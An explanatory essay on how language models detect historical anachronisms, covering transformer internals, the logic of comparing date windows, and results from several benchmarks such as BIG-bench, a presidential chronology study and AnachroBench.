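# How language models represent anachronism, and why their internal representations are hard to read

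## Anachronisms, and what a language model is made of

An anachronism is a person, thing, word or idea placed in a time it cannot belong to. The sentence "Abraham Lincoln turned on the microphone before addressing the crowd at Gettysburg" contains one, because Lincoln spoke at Gettysburg in 1863 and the first practical microphones date from the late 1870s. Apart from one changed word, the sentence comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which the model reads a sentence and answers Yes or No to whether the sentence mixes things that never existed at the same time. In another item, a man speaks into an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

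A language model generates text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers gave it no timeline of inventions, and few documents mention that Lincoln had no microphone, because people seldom write down something so obvious. Much of a sentence about Lincoln turning on a microphone at Gettysburg is also what a word predictor should favour, since speakers do turn on microphones before they address crowds, and Lincoln did address a crowd there. It is therefore puzzling that the model can answer "Yes, anachronistic". Perhaps it learned the relevant dates in training and compares them. Or perhaps "Lincoln" and "microphone" appear together so rarely that the model can answer from the odd pairing alone, without using dates. Both methods would give the same answer, so evidence about which one the model uses has to come partly from the numbers inside it.

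### Too early, too late, out of style

The microphone at Gettysburg is a prochronism, something placed too early. Things placed too late are only sometimes impossible. Inventions rarely vanish, so a present-day character with a quill and a top hat is odd but possible. But people, states and buildings do come to an end, so Lincoln cannot attend a party in 1900, and a film set in 2010 cannot accurately show the Twin Towers on the New York skyline.

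Words can be anachronisms too. In 1440 the humanist Lorenzo Valla exposed the Donation of Constantine, a decree supposedly issued by the emperor Constantine in 315 or 317, as a forgery. Part of his evidence was that it mentions Constantinople, a name the city received only in 330. A speech on controlling slaves, supposedly from 1712, contains the words "program" and "refueling", and scholars now consider it a twentieth-century forgery.

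Anachronism of style or ideas is harder to identify. Examples include a medieval character with modern attitudes and a historian who judges one age by the concerns of another. Language models are prone to it when they write. In the experiments of *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), models wrote as if they were people of an earlier period, and fewer than two thirds of the results passed as plausible. With some models, as many as a fifth of the passages contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 would have written. The Lincoln sentence is a far better subject for a search inside a model, because anyone can settle whether it is anachronistic by checking two dates, while judgements of style are a matter of degree.

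An anachronism is also a particular kind of error, one that only history rules out. If the sentence said that Lincoln spoke at Gettysburg for two hours, it would be false, since he spoke for about two minutes. But nothing about 1863 prevented a longer speech, and a reader would have to know what happened that day to object. If it said that he sneezed eleven times before he began, it would be unlikely but possible. If it said that he floated above the crowd, it would break the laws of nature in any year. Lincoln could not have used a microphone in 1863, but a president speaking into one in 1963 would be routine.

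The instructions in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) rely on this distinction. The question is whether a president *could have* done something in office. Lincoln travelling by railroad and James K. Polk appearing in a photograph count as possible, but George Washington joining a Zoom call does not. Trains existed when Lincoln was president, so it doesn't matter whether he actually boarded one.

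### The sentence goes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which means they publish these numbers so that anyone can run the model and inspect what it computes. The largest open-weight model by parameter count is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). A much smaller one, Gemma 4 E4B, is enough for following the Lincoln sentence. Google DeepMind describes it in its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and *Enemray* (2026), a project that adapts it to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, lists the model's dimensions.

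A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 entries. A common word such as "the" is one token, but the tokenizer may split a rarer name such as "Gettysburg" into two or three. It also splits numbers into digits, so the year 1863 becomes four tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of 2,560 numbers. At this point, "Lincoln" has the same embedding whether the text is about the president or the city in Nebraska.

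The embedding is the start of the token's residual stream, a running list of 2,560 numbers that passes through every layer of the model. Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers. Each has two parts, and each part computes something from the list and adds the result back in:

h′ = h + attention(h and the lists of all earlier tokens)

h″ = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Here h is the token's list of numbers as it enters the layer, and h″ is the list as it leaves. The formulas omit some rescaling steps. A token's list of numbers at one layer is called an activation.

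**Attention** moves information between tokens. A layer of Gemma 4 E4B has eight attention heads that work in parallel. From each token's activation, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. For the current token and each earlier one, the head multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the values. At "microphone", a head that puts most of its weight on "Lincoln" would copy information about Lincoln into the residual stream of "microphone".

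Information travels only forward through the text, so the activations at "Lincoln" are the same whatever comes after it. A clash between Lincoln and the device can first appear at "microphone". "Gettysburg" comes later in the sentence, so it can't affect the activations at "microphone". Anyone searching a model for signs of the anachronism therefore has to examine "microphone" or a later token.

**Feed-forward layers** transform the information at each token separately. In Gemma, they expand the token's 2,560 numbers to 10,240, apply a nonlinear function, and compress the result back to 2,560. Each of the 10,240 values in the middle is a neuron. The nonlinear function lets the layer detect the combination of a specific person with a specific device, whereas a weighted sum alone can only add up the evidence about each.

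Larger models have more of the same parts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model whose dimensions appear in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), divides its feed-forward layers into blocks called experts. It uses only a few experts for each token, so 49 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

| | Gemma 4 E4B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 61 |
| Numbers in the residual stream, per token | 2,560 | 7,168 |
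| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 128 |
| Neurons per feed-forward layer | 10,240 | 3,072 in each of 384 experts (6 active per token), plus one expert that is always active |
| Parameters | about 8 billion | 1.6 trillion |

If the Lincoln sentence is fifteen tokens long, even the small model, Gemma 4 E4B, computes about 1.6 million residual-stream values for it, counting one list per token and layer, and about 6.5 million neuron values.

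The scale of the numbers also changes across layers. In a 46-layer Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the average size of the residual stream grew from roughly 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last, so a change that is large relative to an early activation may be tiny relative to a late one. Some recent designs also depart from plain addition. Gemma 4 E4B has extra embedding tables for individual layers, and DeepSeek's newest model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), mixes its residual stream in a more complex way.

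**The prediction.** After the last layer the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 4 E4B that makes 671 million weights, by the count in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026). The result is a score s for each possible next token, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

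p(token) = e^s(token) ÷ (the sum of e^s over all tokens)

An anachronism can affect these probabilities at two points. The model may give "microphone" a low probability after the words "Abraham Lincoln turned on the", or it may give "Yes" a high probability after it has processed the whole sentence and a question about it. The second is a clearer sign of the anachronism's effect, because "microphone" might have a low probability only because "charm" fits better.

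**Training** sets the parameters, which start out random. The model predicts each next token in a piece of real text, and the training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives 4.6. In a method called gradient descent, the program uses calculus to work out how a small change in each parameter would change the penalty, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens and then, as is usual, trained it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Any information about dates and inventions that ends up in the parameters is there because it helped to lower the penalty.

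### Three senses of "represent"

Whether a model represents Lincoln's dates is a question about its activations. One could look for the dates in a single neuron or in a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers of an activation. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. For example, with three numbers instead of 2,560, the activation (2, −1, 3) extends 3.6 units along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), since 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. A model could encode a person's century as this distance, with every number in the activation contributing a little. It can use more of these directions than an activation has numbers.

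Finding a direction of this kind could support different claims, depending on what "represent" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the meanings into three levels. Applied to the Lincoln sentence, these levels give three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the activations vary with the fact in question. This condition is easy to meet. The tokens "Abraham Lincoln" and "George Washington" have different embeddings, so anyone with an encyclopedia could work out when each man lived from the embeddings alone, before the first layer runs. Baker and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents excitement.

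The next claim is that the information can be decoded, meaning that a simple procedure can extract it. The usual test is linear. Activations must line up by year along a single direction, including activations for people the researcher did not use to find that direction. Signals from the human retina fail this kind of test for objects. They contain everything needed to identify a cat, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear procedure could pick the cat out.

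The strongest claim is that the model uses the information to produce its answer. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) counts brain activity as a representation only if other regions read out the information and this affects behaviour. For the Lincoln sentence, the test would be to shift the activation along the supposed date direction, from the 1860s to the 1960s, and see whether the answer changes from Yes to No.

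A model represents Lincoln's dates in the full sense only if all three claims hold, and evidence for one does not establish the next. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collect cases where some of these claims hold but others do not. Researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and how accurately researchers can decode a property is a poor guide to how much it matters to the output.

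Negative results need the same care. A linear procedure that finds no dates may have missed dates stored in some other form. If an intervention leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have used the information before the intervention. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disabled attention heads and later parts of the model partly made up for the loss.

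## What a judgement of historical impossibility requires

Most people can immediately answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", even though the question contains no date. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) use it as the main example for StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes/no questions that mostly leave the reasoning steps unstated. They contrast it with "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", which has the same answer for the same reason but makes clear what to look up. As a rule of thumb, they call a question implicit if explaining the steps requires new content words, which in this case are "invented" and "die".

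Crowd workers broke each question into steps that either retrieve a fact from Wikipedia or perform a logical operation on facts already retrieved. In Hugging Face's *task168 strategyqa question decomposition*, an exercise built from the dataset, the steps for Aristotle are to find out when the laptop appeared and when Aristotle died, then check whether he died before it appeared. Geva and colleagues reject the alternative of listing everything Aristotle used and looking for a laptop, because no source could supply the list. When two workers separately broke down the same 50 questions, they took the same approach in 44 cases. So people largely agree on how to justify such answers, though this doesn't show how people or models arrive at them.

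For the Lincoln sentence, the whole judgement comes to four steps:

1. Identify the entities: Lincoln the president, his speech at Gettysburg, and a microphone that he uses there.
2. Recall an availability window for each, which is the span of years in which a person was alive, or a thing existed or could be used.
3. Compare the windows to see whether they share any moment.
4. Turn the result into a verdict.

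In the last step, the answer depends on how the question is worded. If the windows do not overlap, the answer to "Is this an anachronism?" is Yes, but the answer to "Could this have happened?" is No.

### Finding the windows

Identifying the entities can also take knowledge. Another StrategyQA question is whether the 40th president of the United States forwarded lolcats to his friends. Answering it requires knowing that this president was Ronald Reagan, who died in 2004, and that lolcats are captioned cat pictures, which spread online from about 2005. The relation between the entities matters too. A biographer of Lincoln turning on a microphone is not an anachronism, because people can write about someone who lived at a different time.

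Recalling something's time window is harder when it has no useful date of its own. One question in the Hugging Face exercise is whether someone could make rosewater during the Silurian, which ended about 420 million years ago. The worker who broke down the question traced rosewater to roses, and roses to flowering plants, which evolved hundreds of millions of years later.

Sometimes the judgement has to use the date of an event rather than a person's lifetime. Ulysses S. Grant lived until 1885 and could have spoken into a microphone in old age, but he could not have used one to address his troops at the siege of Vicksburg in 1863. In Lincoln's case, his lifetime and the date of the event lead to the same judgement.

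The microphone's date depends on what counts as a microphone. Emile Berliner invented one in 1877, according to the Franklin Institute's *Case Files*, while Lemelson-MIT's *David Hughes* dates Hughes's unveiling of the carbon microphone to 1878. Charles Wheatstone had already used the word in 1827. Hughes argued that a microphone needs neither a diaphragm nor carbon, which, as The Engineer's *July 1878 the invention of the microphone* points out, differs from the word's meaning today. Philipp Reis built a crude electrical sound transmitter in Germany in 1861, which would make the Lincoln sentence possible on a very loose definition. On a strict one, the sentence needs a loudspeaker system that can reach a crowd, and those arrived only in the 1910s. The late 1870s are a reasonable compromise.

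Some judgements need more exact dates than others. One of the facts supplied with the Aristotle question places the invention of the laptop in the 19th century, roughly a hundred years too early. The judgement is still correct, because Aristotle died in 322 BC. But Lincoln died only twelve years before Berliner invented his microphone, so dating the microphone a hundred years too early would reverse the judgement.

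### The overlap condition

Entities can share a moment only if the latest start is no later than the earliest end:

max(start₁, …, startₙ) ≤ min(end₁, …, endₙ)

Lincoln's speech starts and ends in 1863. The microphone starts in 1877 and has no end, so we can write its end as infinity. The latest start, 1877, is 14 years after the earliest end, 1863, so the condition fails.

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* uses this formula to determine whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. For a group of any size, it is enough to check every pair, because if the members share no common time, the one with the latest start and the one with the earliest end do not overlap.

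Databases that store a start and an end date with each fact rely on similar comparisons. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate test questions from such databases using a standard list of 13 ways two intervals can relate, such as "before", "overlap" and "during". Only "before" and "after" violate the condition. "Meet" is a borderline case because one interval ends just as the other starts. If dates are recorded only by year, a person who died in January 1877 and a device built that December would pass the test, so a pass does not guarantee that the two coexisted.

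### When a subtraction is enough

With a person and an invention still in use, only one thing can go wrong. The person may have died before the invention appeared. A single number captures this:

score = start of object − end of person

A positive score means the pairing is impossible. For Lincoln and the microphone, the score is the year the microphone was invented minus the year Lincoln died, or 1877 − 1865 = 12. Barack Obama is alive, so the end of his window lies in the future and his score is negative. The score is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of its inputs, with a weight of +1 for the invention date and −1 for the end of the person's window. To compute it, a model would need only two date codes (patterns in its activations that vary with the year) and a subtraction.

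Even comparing a person's death date with a device's invention date takes some abstraction, because the model must represent both on a common scale. It must also keep the two dates distinguishable. If it added both along the same direction, Lincoln and the microphone would give 1865 + 1877 = 3742. A person who died in 1900 and a device from 1842 would also give 3742, but that person could have used the device, while Lincoln could not have used a microphone.

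The ease of the linear case creates a problem for researchers, because a linear probe also computes a weighted sum. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. Suppose that attention has copied both dates into the activation at the last token and that the model does nothing more with them. A probe trained to tell anachronistic sentences from ordinary ones could learn to subtract the dates itself and get most answers right, although the model never compared them.

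### Crossed pairs

Two people, unlike a person and a microphone, can miss each other in either direction, because both of their windows close. The smallest example that causes trouble for a linear score takes two presidents and two queens:

| | Queen Victoria (1819–1901) | Elizabeth II (1926–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham Lincoln (1809–1865) | Possible: 1819 ≤ 1865 | Impossible: 1926 > 1865 |
| Barack Obama (born 1961) | Impossible: 1961 > 1901 | Possible: 1961 ≤ 2022 |

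Suppose that the activation for a pair is just a code for the president added to a code for the queen. Any linear score then splits into a part f that depends on the president and a part g that depends on the queen. The two possible pairs have a combined score of

[f(Lincoln) + g(Victoria)] + [f(Obama) + g(Elizabeth)]

and the two impossible pairs have a combined score of

[f(Lincoln) + g(Elizabeth)] + [f(Obama) + g(Victoria)]

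These are the same four numbers in a different order, so the totals are equal. Suppose some threshold t separated the pairs, with both impossible pairs above t and both possible pairs at or below it. The impossible pairs would then total more than 2t and the possible pairs at most 2t, which contradicts the equality. The proof holds for codes of any length and content, so even codes containing complete biographies of all four people would not help if the model only added them together.

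Objects that stay in use forever cannot produce the pattern in which one object is impossible only for Lincoln and another only for Obama, because an invention that comes too late for Obama also comes too late for Lincoln.

Some nonlinear step therefore has to combine the dates. Two neurons are enough if each outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. One receives the queen's birth year minus the president's death year, and the other receives the president's birth year minus the queen's death year. Their outputs add up to 61 for Lincoln and Elizabeth, 60 for Obama and Victoria, and zero for both possible pairs. A transformer's feed-forward layers could easily do this, but whether trained models do anything similar is an empirical question.

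### Answers without dates

A model that handles crossed pairs correctly must combine information about both people, but not necessarily their dates. It may have memorized that Obama met Elizabeth II and that Lincoln could not have. Or it may label Lincoln and Victoria "old" and Obama and Elizabeth "modern", and reject pairs whose labels differ. Either method gets all four pairs right. The co-occurrence shortcut, which rates a sentence by how often its words appear together in text, would probably do well too, because much has been written about Obama's visits to the queen.

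To tell these methods apart, one needs cases in which they give different answers:

| Method | Close dates | Rare people and objects | Contemporaries never mentioned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date comparison | Right if the recalled dates are exact enough | Right if the model knows the dates | Possible (right) |
| Co-occurrence shortcut | Unrelated to the size of the gap | Too few mentions to judge, so likely to reject even possible pairs | Impossible (wrong) |
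| Memorized verdicts | Right only for pairs that the training text discusses | Nothing to recall | Nothing to recall |
| Era stereotypes | Often wrong within an era or near its edge | Right if a name or setting gives away the era | Possible if both have the same label (right) |

The co-occurrence shortcut is the easiest to find counterexamples for. Many texts mention both Lincoln and Martin Luther King Jr., because King gave his most famous speech at the Lincoln Memorial, but the two could never have met, since King was born in 1929, long after Lincoln died. Few texts mention Lincoln together with the Estonian poet Lydia Koidula, who was born in 1843, yet their lives overlapped by more than twenty years. The sentence "Lincoln had no microphone at Gettysburg" is also a useful test, because it contains the odd pairing of Lincoln and a microphone but no anachronism.

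A model that has memorized a verdict can appear to reason about dates when it is tested on a single question. For example, a popular piece of internet trivia says that a samurai could have sent Lincoln a fax, because Alexander Bain patented an early fax machine in 1843. A model may have read this many times. If it has only memorized the trivia, it should find the same question harder when Lincoln is replaced with James Buchanan, who died in 1868, whereas a model that compares dates should find both versions equally easy.

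Era stereotypes are a more serious rival to date comparison, because they work so well on typical examples. A model can answer the Aristotle question from "ancient philosopher, modern machine" without using any dates. But stereotypes can miss that Lincoln could not have used dynamite, because both belong to the nineteenth century and Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, two years after Lincoln's death. They can also make a possible pairing look impossible, as with the fax machine, which is older than it seems. Stereotypes differ from date comparison only in degree. If a model divided history into decades instead of "old" and "modern", its labels would be rough dates, and comparing them would be a rough version of the overlap condition. Examples with close dates therefore test how finely a model divides history.

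Mistakes about rare entities are harder to interpret, because a model that compares dates will also fail if it does not know the dates. The chronology study first asks the model for the year of each item and keeps only the items it dates correctly, so a later mistake is more likely to come from the comparison than from recall.

Geva and colleagues tried to keep shortcuts out while they collected their questions. They rejected a new question if at least four of five language models answered it correctly. To detect recurring patterns, they also kept retraining three more models on the questions collected so far, and rejected a question if all three answered it correctly. The filters removed 3,305 questions, more than half of those written. But a model can also answer correctly because it has learned the facts, so this procedure removes easy questions as well as flawed ones. Even after the filtering,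 a model that saw only the question was right 64 percent of the time, against 54 percent for always giving the more common answer, and that margin could come from knowledge or from shortcuts.

Asking a model to state its dates helps only a little. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, checking the dates in their explanations as well as their answers, and found that a correct answer came with a wrong date 21.7 percent of the time on average. One model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. A correct answer with a wrong date might mean that the model used no dates, used rough ones, or gave an explanation that had little to do with how it reached the answer.

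### Where dates are not enough

Inventions seldom become available all at once. In the chronology study, the researchers therefore define a grey zone for some technologies, from the invention to the first recorded use by a sitting president, and leave out any president whose term overlaps it. They still seem to have marked one correct answer as wrong. GPT-4.1 answered that Grant could not have used the White House telephone while president, and the researchers counted this as an error because telephones existed by 1877. But by their own account, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office.

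Availability also depends on place. Tomatoes existed in Julius Caesar's lifetime, so comparing dates alone would not rule out his eating one. But they grew only in the Americas, so no Roman could have obtained one.

Some events are possible but hard to believe. Rutherford B. Hayes died in 1893, when Dwight D. Eisenhower was two years old. GPT-4.1's response to a question about the pair first stated that they could not have met, then that their lives overlapped and a meeting was chronologically possible but implausible. The researchers had been asking whether historical figures could have exchanged letters with a president. They replaced that question with whether the people were alive at the same time, which has a definite answer.

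Fiction can move people to another time. In the 1989 film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*, two teenagers bring Lincoln to the present in a time machine, and he addresses an assembly at their high school. A microphone would fit that scene. The reader has to follow where Lincoln is in the story, because his birth and death dates no longer determine whether an object is out of place. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, by contrast, a clock strikes in ancient Rome. The clock is part of the plot, but it is still an anachronism because nothing in the story explains it.

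Ideas are the hardest to date. A Lincoln who worries about his "carbon footprint" is anachronistic because of the phrase alone. But if he worries that smoke from factories is warming the planet, every word would have been familiar in 1863, and the reader needs to know the history of the idea. John Tyndall was measuring how gases absorb heat in 1859, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and most of the public began to worry about warming nearly a century later. Which of these dates is the earliest that Lincoln's belief would have been possible depends on exactly what he is supposed to believe.

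## How well language models detect anachronisms

A few years ago, language models could barely do the task that the Lincoln sentence comes from. The Papers With Code 2 leaderboard *Word Sense Disambiguation on BIG-bench (Anachronisms)* lists Google DeepMind's Gopher at 56.4 percent accuracy after seeing five solved examples, when random guessing would get 50 percent. Chinchilla, which followed in 2022, reached 69.1 percent with a quarter of Gopher's parameters but more than four times as much training text.

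The task has since become routine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 150 of the items to twelve recent models, and classed them as "Standard" tasks rather than the "Hard" ones meant to challenge current systems. It is also hard to tell from a single score where a model goes wrong. BIG-bench's task list tags the anachronisms with "common sense", "implicit reasoning" and "word sense disambiguation", which are very different abilities. Later tests vary one thing at a time.

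### Presidents and technologies

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* provides the most systematic results for text. The researchers paired US presidents with 12 to 15 activities that became possible at a known date, such as flying in an airplane or making a telephone call. They gave the resulting statements in batches to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model had to label each one "Possible" or "Not possible" without explanation, so it could not work out the dates in writing first.

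Given six statements at a time, GPT-4.1 was 99.5 percent accurate when all or none of them were possible, and 99.8 percent accurate when half were. Given twenty at a time, its accuracy stayed above 98 percent.

These figures are weaker evidence of how models detect anachronisms than they seem. A model could easily recognize George Washington on a Zoom call as an anachronism either by comparing dates or from a rough sense of era. Closer cases would help distinguish the two methods, but the researchers removed many of them by leaving out presidents who served around the time a technology arrived, which kept the correct answers clear.

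The few errors are more revealing. Leaving aside Grant's White House telephone, which GPT-4.1 was right to reject, the researchers list these:

| Statement ("while president") | Term | GPT-4.1 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Quincy Adams appeared in a photograph | 1825–1829 | Possible | Not possible |
| William Henry Harrison travelled by railroad | 1841 | Not possible | Possible |
| Zachary Taylor appeared in a photograph | 1849–1850 | Not possible | Possible |
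| Millard Fillmore appeared in a photograph | 1850–1853 | Not possible | Possible |
| George W. Bush used generative AI | 2001–2009 | Possible | Not possible |
| Barack Obama used generative AI | 2009–2017 | Possible | Not possible |

GPT-4.1 was not consistently applying one start date for photography, since no single date could allow a photograph of Adams in the 1820s and rule out one of Taylor in 1849. The instructions also gave a photograph of James K. Polk, the president just before Taylor, as an example of something possible. Adams sat for a famous photograph in 1843, fourteen years after he left office, and texts that connect him with early photography may have influenced the answer. That would be a co-occurrence shortcut, though the answers alone cannot confirm it.

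Harrison was president for only a month. He could have taken a train in that time but may never have done so, and GPT-4.1 may have answered whether he did rather than whether he could have. Obama's case depends partly on definitions, since researchers were already generating images with neural networks in his second term. The error about Bush is harder to excuse. A stereotype that groups recent presidents and recent technology together as "modern" would produce the errors about Obama and Bush.

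The researchers' preliminary check of what the model knows covers only the years when presidencies began and historical events took place. The anachronism questions also depend on when technologies appeared and when presidents were born and died, so some errors could still be failures of recall.

### Groups of presidents

In a harder version, the researchers asked whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time, which requires the full overlap condition. They told GPT-4.1 to consider only lifetimes, and again allowed no explanation. These are its accuracies for batches of six questions:

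| Presidents in each group | All six groups overlap | None overlap | Three overlap, three do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% | 85.4% |

Almost all of the decline comes from groups that did overlap. GPT-4.1 rarely answered that presidents from different times had overlapped, but it answered No for more than a third of the groups of four that had. A model that just answered No more often as the list of names got longer would show the same pattern, so the 95.5 percent is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 compared anything.

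GPT-4.1 may date presidents by their time in office rather than their lifetimes. John Adams left office sixty years before Lincoln took office, but both men were alive from 1809 to 1826. Someone who thinks of Adams as a founder and Lincoln as a Civil War president could easily miss the overlap.

If GPT-4.1 judged each group separately, its accuracy on a half-and-half batch should be about the average of its accuracies on the two uniform ones. For groups of four, that average is 79 percent, but it scored 85.4 percent. The gap is similar for pairs and groups of three. The other questions in the batch apparently influenced its answers. A model that tends to give a mixture of Yes and No answers will do well on a mixed batch and badly when every answer is Yes.

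Memorized answers cannot explain much here, because there are 123,410 ways to choose four presidents from the 43 in the study, and very few of those combinations can have appeared in the training text.

### Written reasoning

The same study also asked models to put events and presidents in chronological order. GPT-4.1 ordered two twentieth-century events correctly in all 20 trials, but five events in only 45 percent of trials and ten in only 10 percent. It did better with presidents, ordering ten correctly in 36 percent of trials, but it never ordered a list of 30 or more correctly.

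When given all 43 presidents, GPT-4.1 put the names in almost perfect relative order, doing better than it did with a random selection of 15 or 20. But in 95 percent of the 43-name trials, it added someone who was not on the list. The researchers had left out only Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who served non-consecutive terms, so the additions must have been one or both of them. The model seems to have recited the standard list of presidents instead of sorting the names it was given.

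Written reasoning removed these problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly as GPT-4.1 when it had to answer at once, but with written reasoning it ordered every list perfectly, up to all 43 names. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also perfect at medium and high reasoning effort, but at minimal effort it failed on long lists like the others. Reasoning helped just as much when Claude had to select the right presidents before sorting them. When asked for those born in Ohio or Virginia, it chose exactly the right set in 2 of 100 trials without reasoning and in 98 with it.

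In one trial, Claude begins its written reasoning by listing the presidents' terms in office and marking the names that are "not on the list" before sorting. The same approach should work for groups of four, because once the birth and death years are written out, the model only has to find the latest birth and the earliest death. The researchers gave the anachronism questions only to GPT-4.1, so they did not measure whether reasoning helps, but it very likely would.

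### Having the dates and using them

A model may miss an anachronism because it has not learned the relevant dates or because it does not use them. In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these explanations, using models that take images as well as text. They collected photographs from eight countries, taken between 1870 and 1929, and had an image generator insert an object that was invented or became common only after 1930, such as a helicopter, a drone or a golf cart. After human annotators checked the results, 1,600 pairs of original and edited photographs remained.

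For each photograph, the researchers asked whether the object was in the image and, separately, whether the scene was consistent with a stated country and period. Models often recognized the object but still accepted the scene. Of the edited photographs in which each model recognized the object, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 73.8 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.1 percent, and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B 22.8 percent, although Llama was among the best at recognizing the objects. Human volunteers rejected 88.9 percent on a smaller set.

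The four commercial models accepted between 84 and 99.6 percent of scenes in which the researchers had inserted objects that belonged to the period, so the stronger models were not just reacting to signs of editing.

How often models rejected a scene depended heavily on the kind of object in it. Averaged over all 18 models, which date from 2025 or earlier, models spotted traffic cones almost as easily as helicopters. But after spotting the object, they rejected 59.9 percent of the scenes with a helicopter and only 20.1 percent of those with a traffic cone, even though both objects are too recent for the photographs. This is roughly what one would expect from era stereotypes, since a helicopter looks modern, while a traffic cone is an ordinary thing whose age few people think about. The same result would also occur if the models had never learned when traffic cones appeared.

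To investigate further, Park and colleagues chose 84 difficult pairs. Six models had all recognized the object in these and accepted the original photograph, but at least four of the six had wrongly accepted the edited one. The researchers then repeated the question about the scene with a note that named the object and gave the period when it was invented or became common. A model had to judge both photographs correctly to score:

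| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 4.8% | 1.2% |

GPT-4o can compare a date with a period when it is given both. Giving Llama and CogVLM2 the date made no useful difference. They still got almost none of the pairs right, even though they only had to compare an object from after 1930 with a scene from before then.

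Park and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-4o had lacked the dates, because the note also drew attention to the object. GPT-4o may already have had the information that drones are recent but failed to take the drone into account when it judged the scene as a whole. Testing a note that named the object without dating it would help distinguish these explanations. Park and colleagues also point out that "Yes" always meant "consistent" in their questions, so they could not measure how much a general tendency to answer "Yes" contributed to the errors.

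### When nobody asks

All these tests use direct questions about whether something fits its time, which ordinary users seldom ask. A user might instead ask, "What did Lincoln say into the microphone at Gettysburg?" A good answer has to correct the assumption that there was a microphone. A model that passes every test described so far could still accept that assumption and invent a quotation.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the six models to judge the 84 difficult edited photographs and state their evidence. The models mentioned the inserted object in 165 of 175 explanations for correct answers, but in only 28 of 329 for incorrect ones. All six had identified these same objects when a question pointed to them. When asked about the whole scene, they usually left out the object and accepted the photograph.

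*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930, and 62 of its questions contain a similar trap. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the perspective of an American radio handbook of 1924. A model can easily list the antenna's real advantages, but the antenna did not exist until the 1940s, so the right answer is "insufficient information".

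The best models seem to handle these questions well. The 62 questions belong to a category of 234 on knowledge and inference, in which Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 percent. That is about four wrong answers, so even if all of them were among the 62, it got 58 right. GPT-4o scored 65 percent in the category. However, the models are instructed to answer "insufficient information" whenever a question could not have been answered at the time. This warns them about the problem in advance, so the result does not show how well they do when a user asks about Lincoln's microphone without such a warning.

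### Writing in the voice of another period

When a model writes as if it were 1914, it has to avoid anachronisms of its own. The first experiment in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tested whether example passages help it do so. The researchers gave GPT-4o a passage from a book published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, then estimated when each continuation was written. Its estimates clustered in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty passages instead of one did not help.

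Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, worked much better. After fine-tuning on about two thousand examples from the period, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced text whose estimated dates were almost indistinguishable from those of real books.

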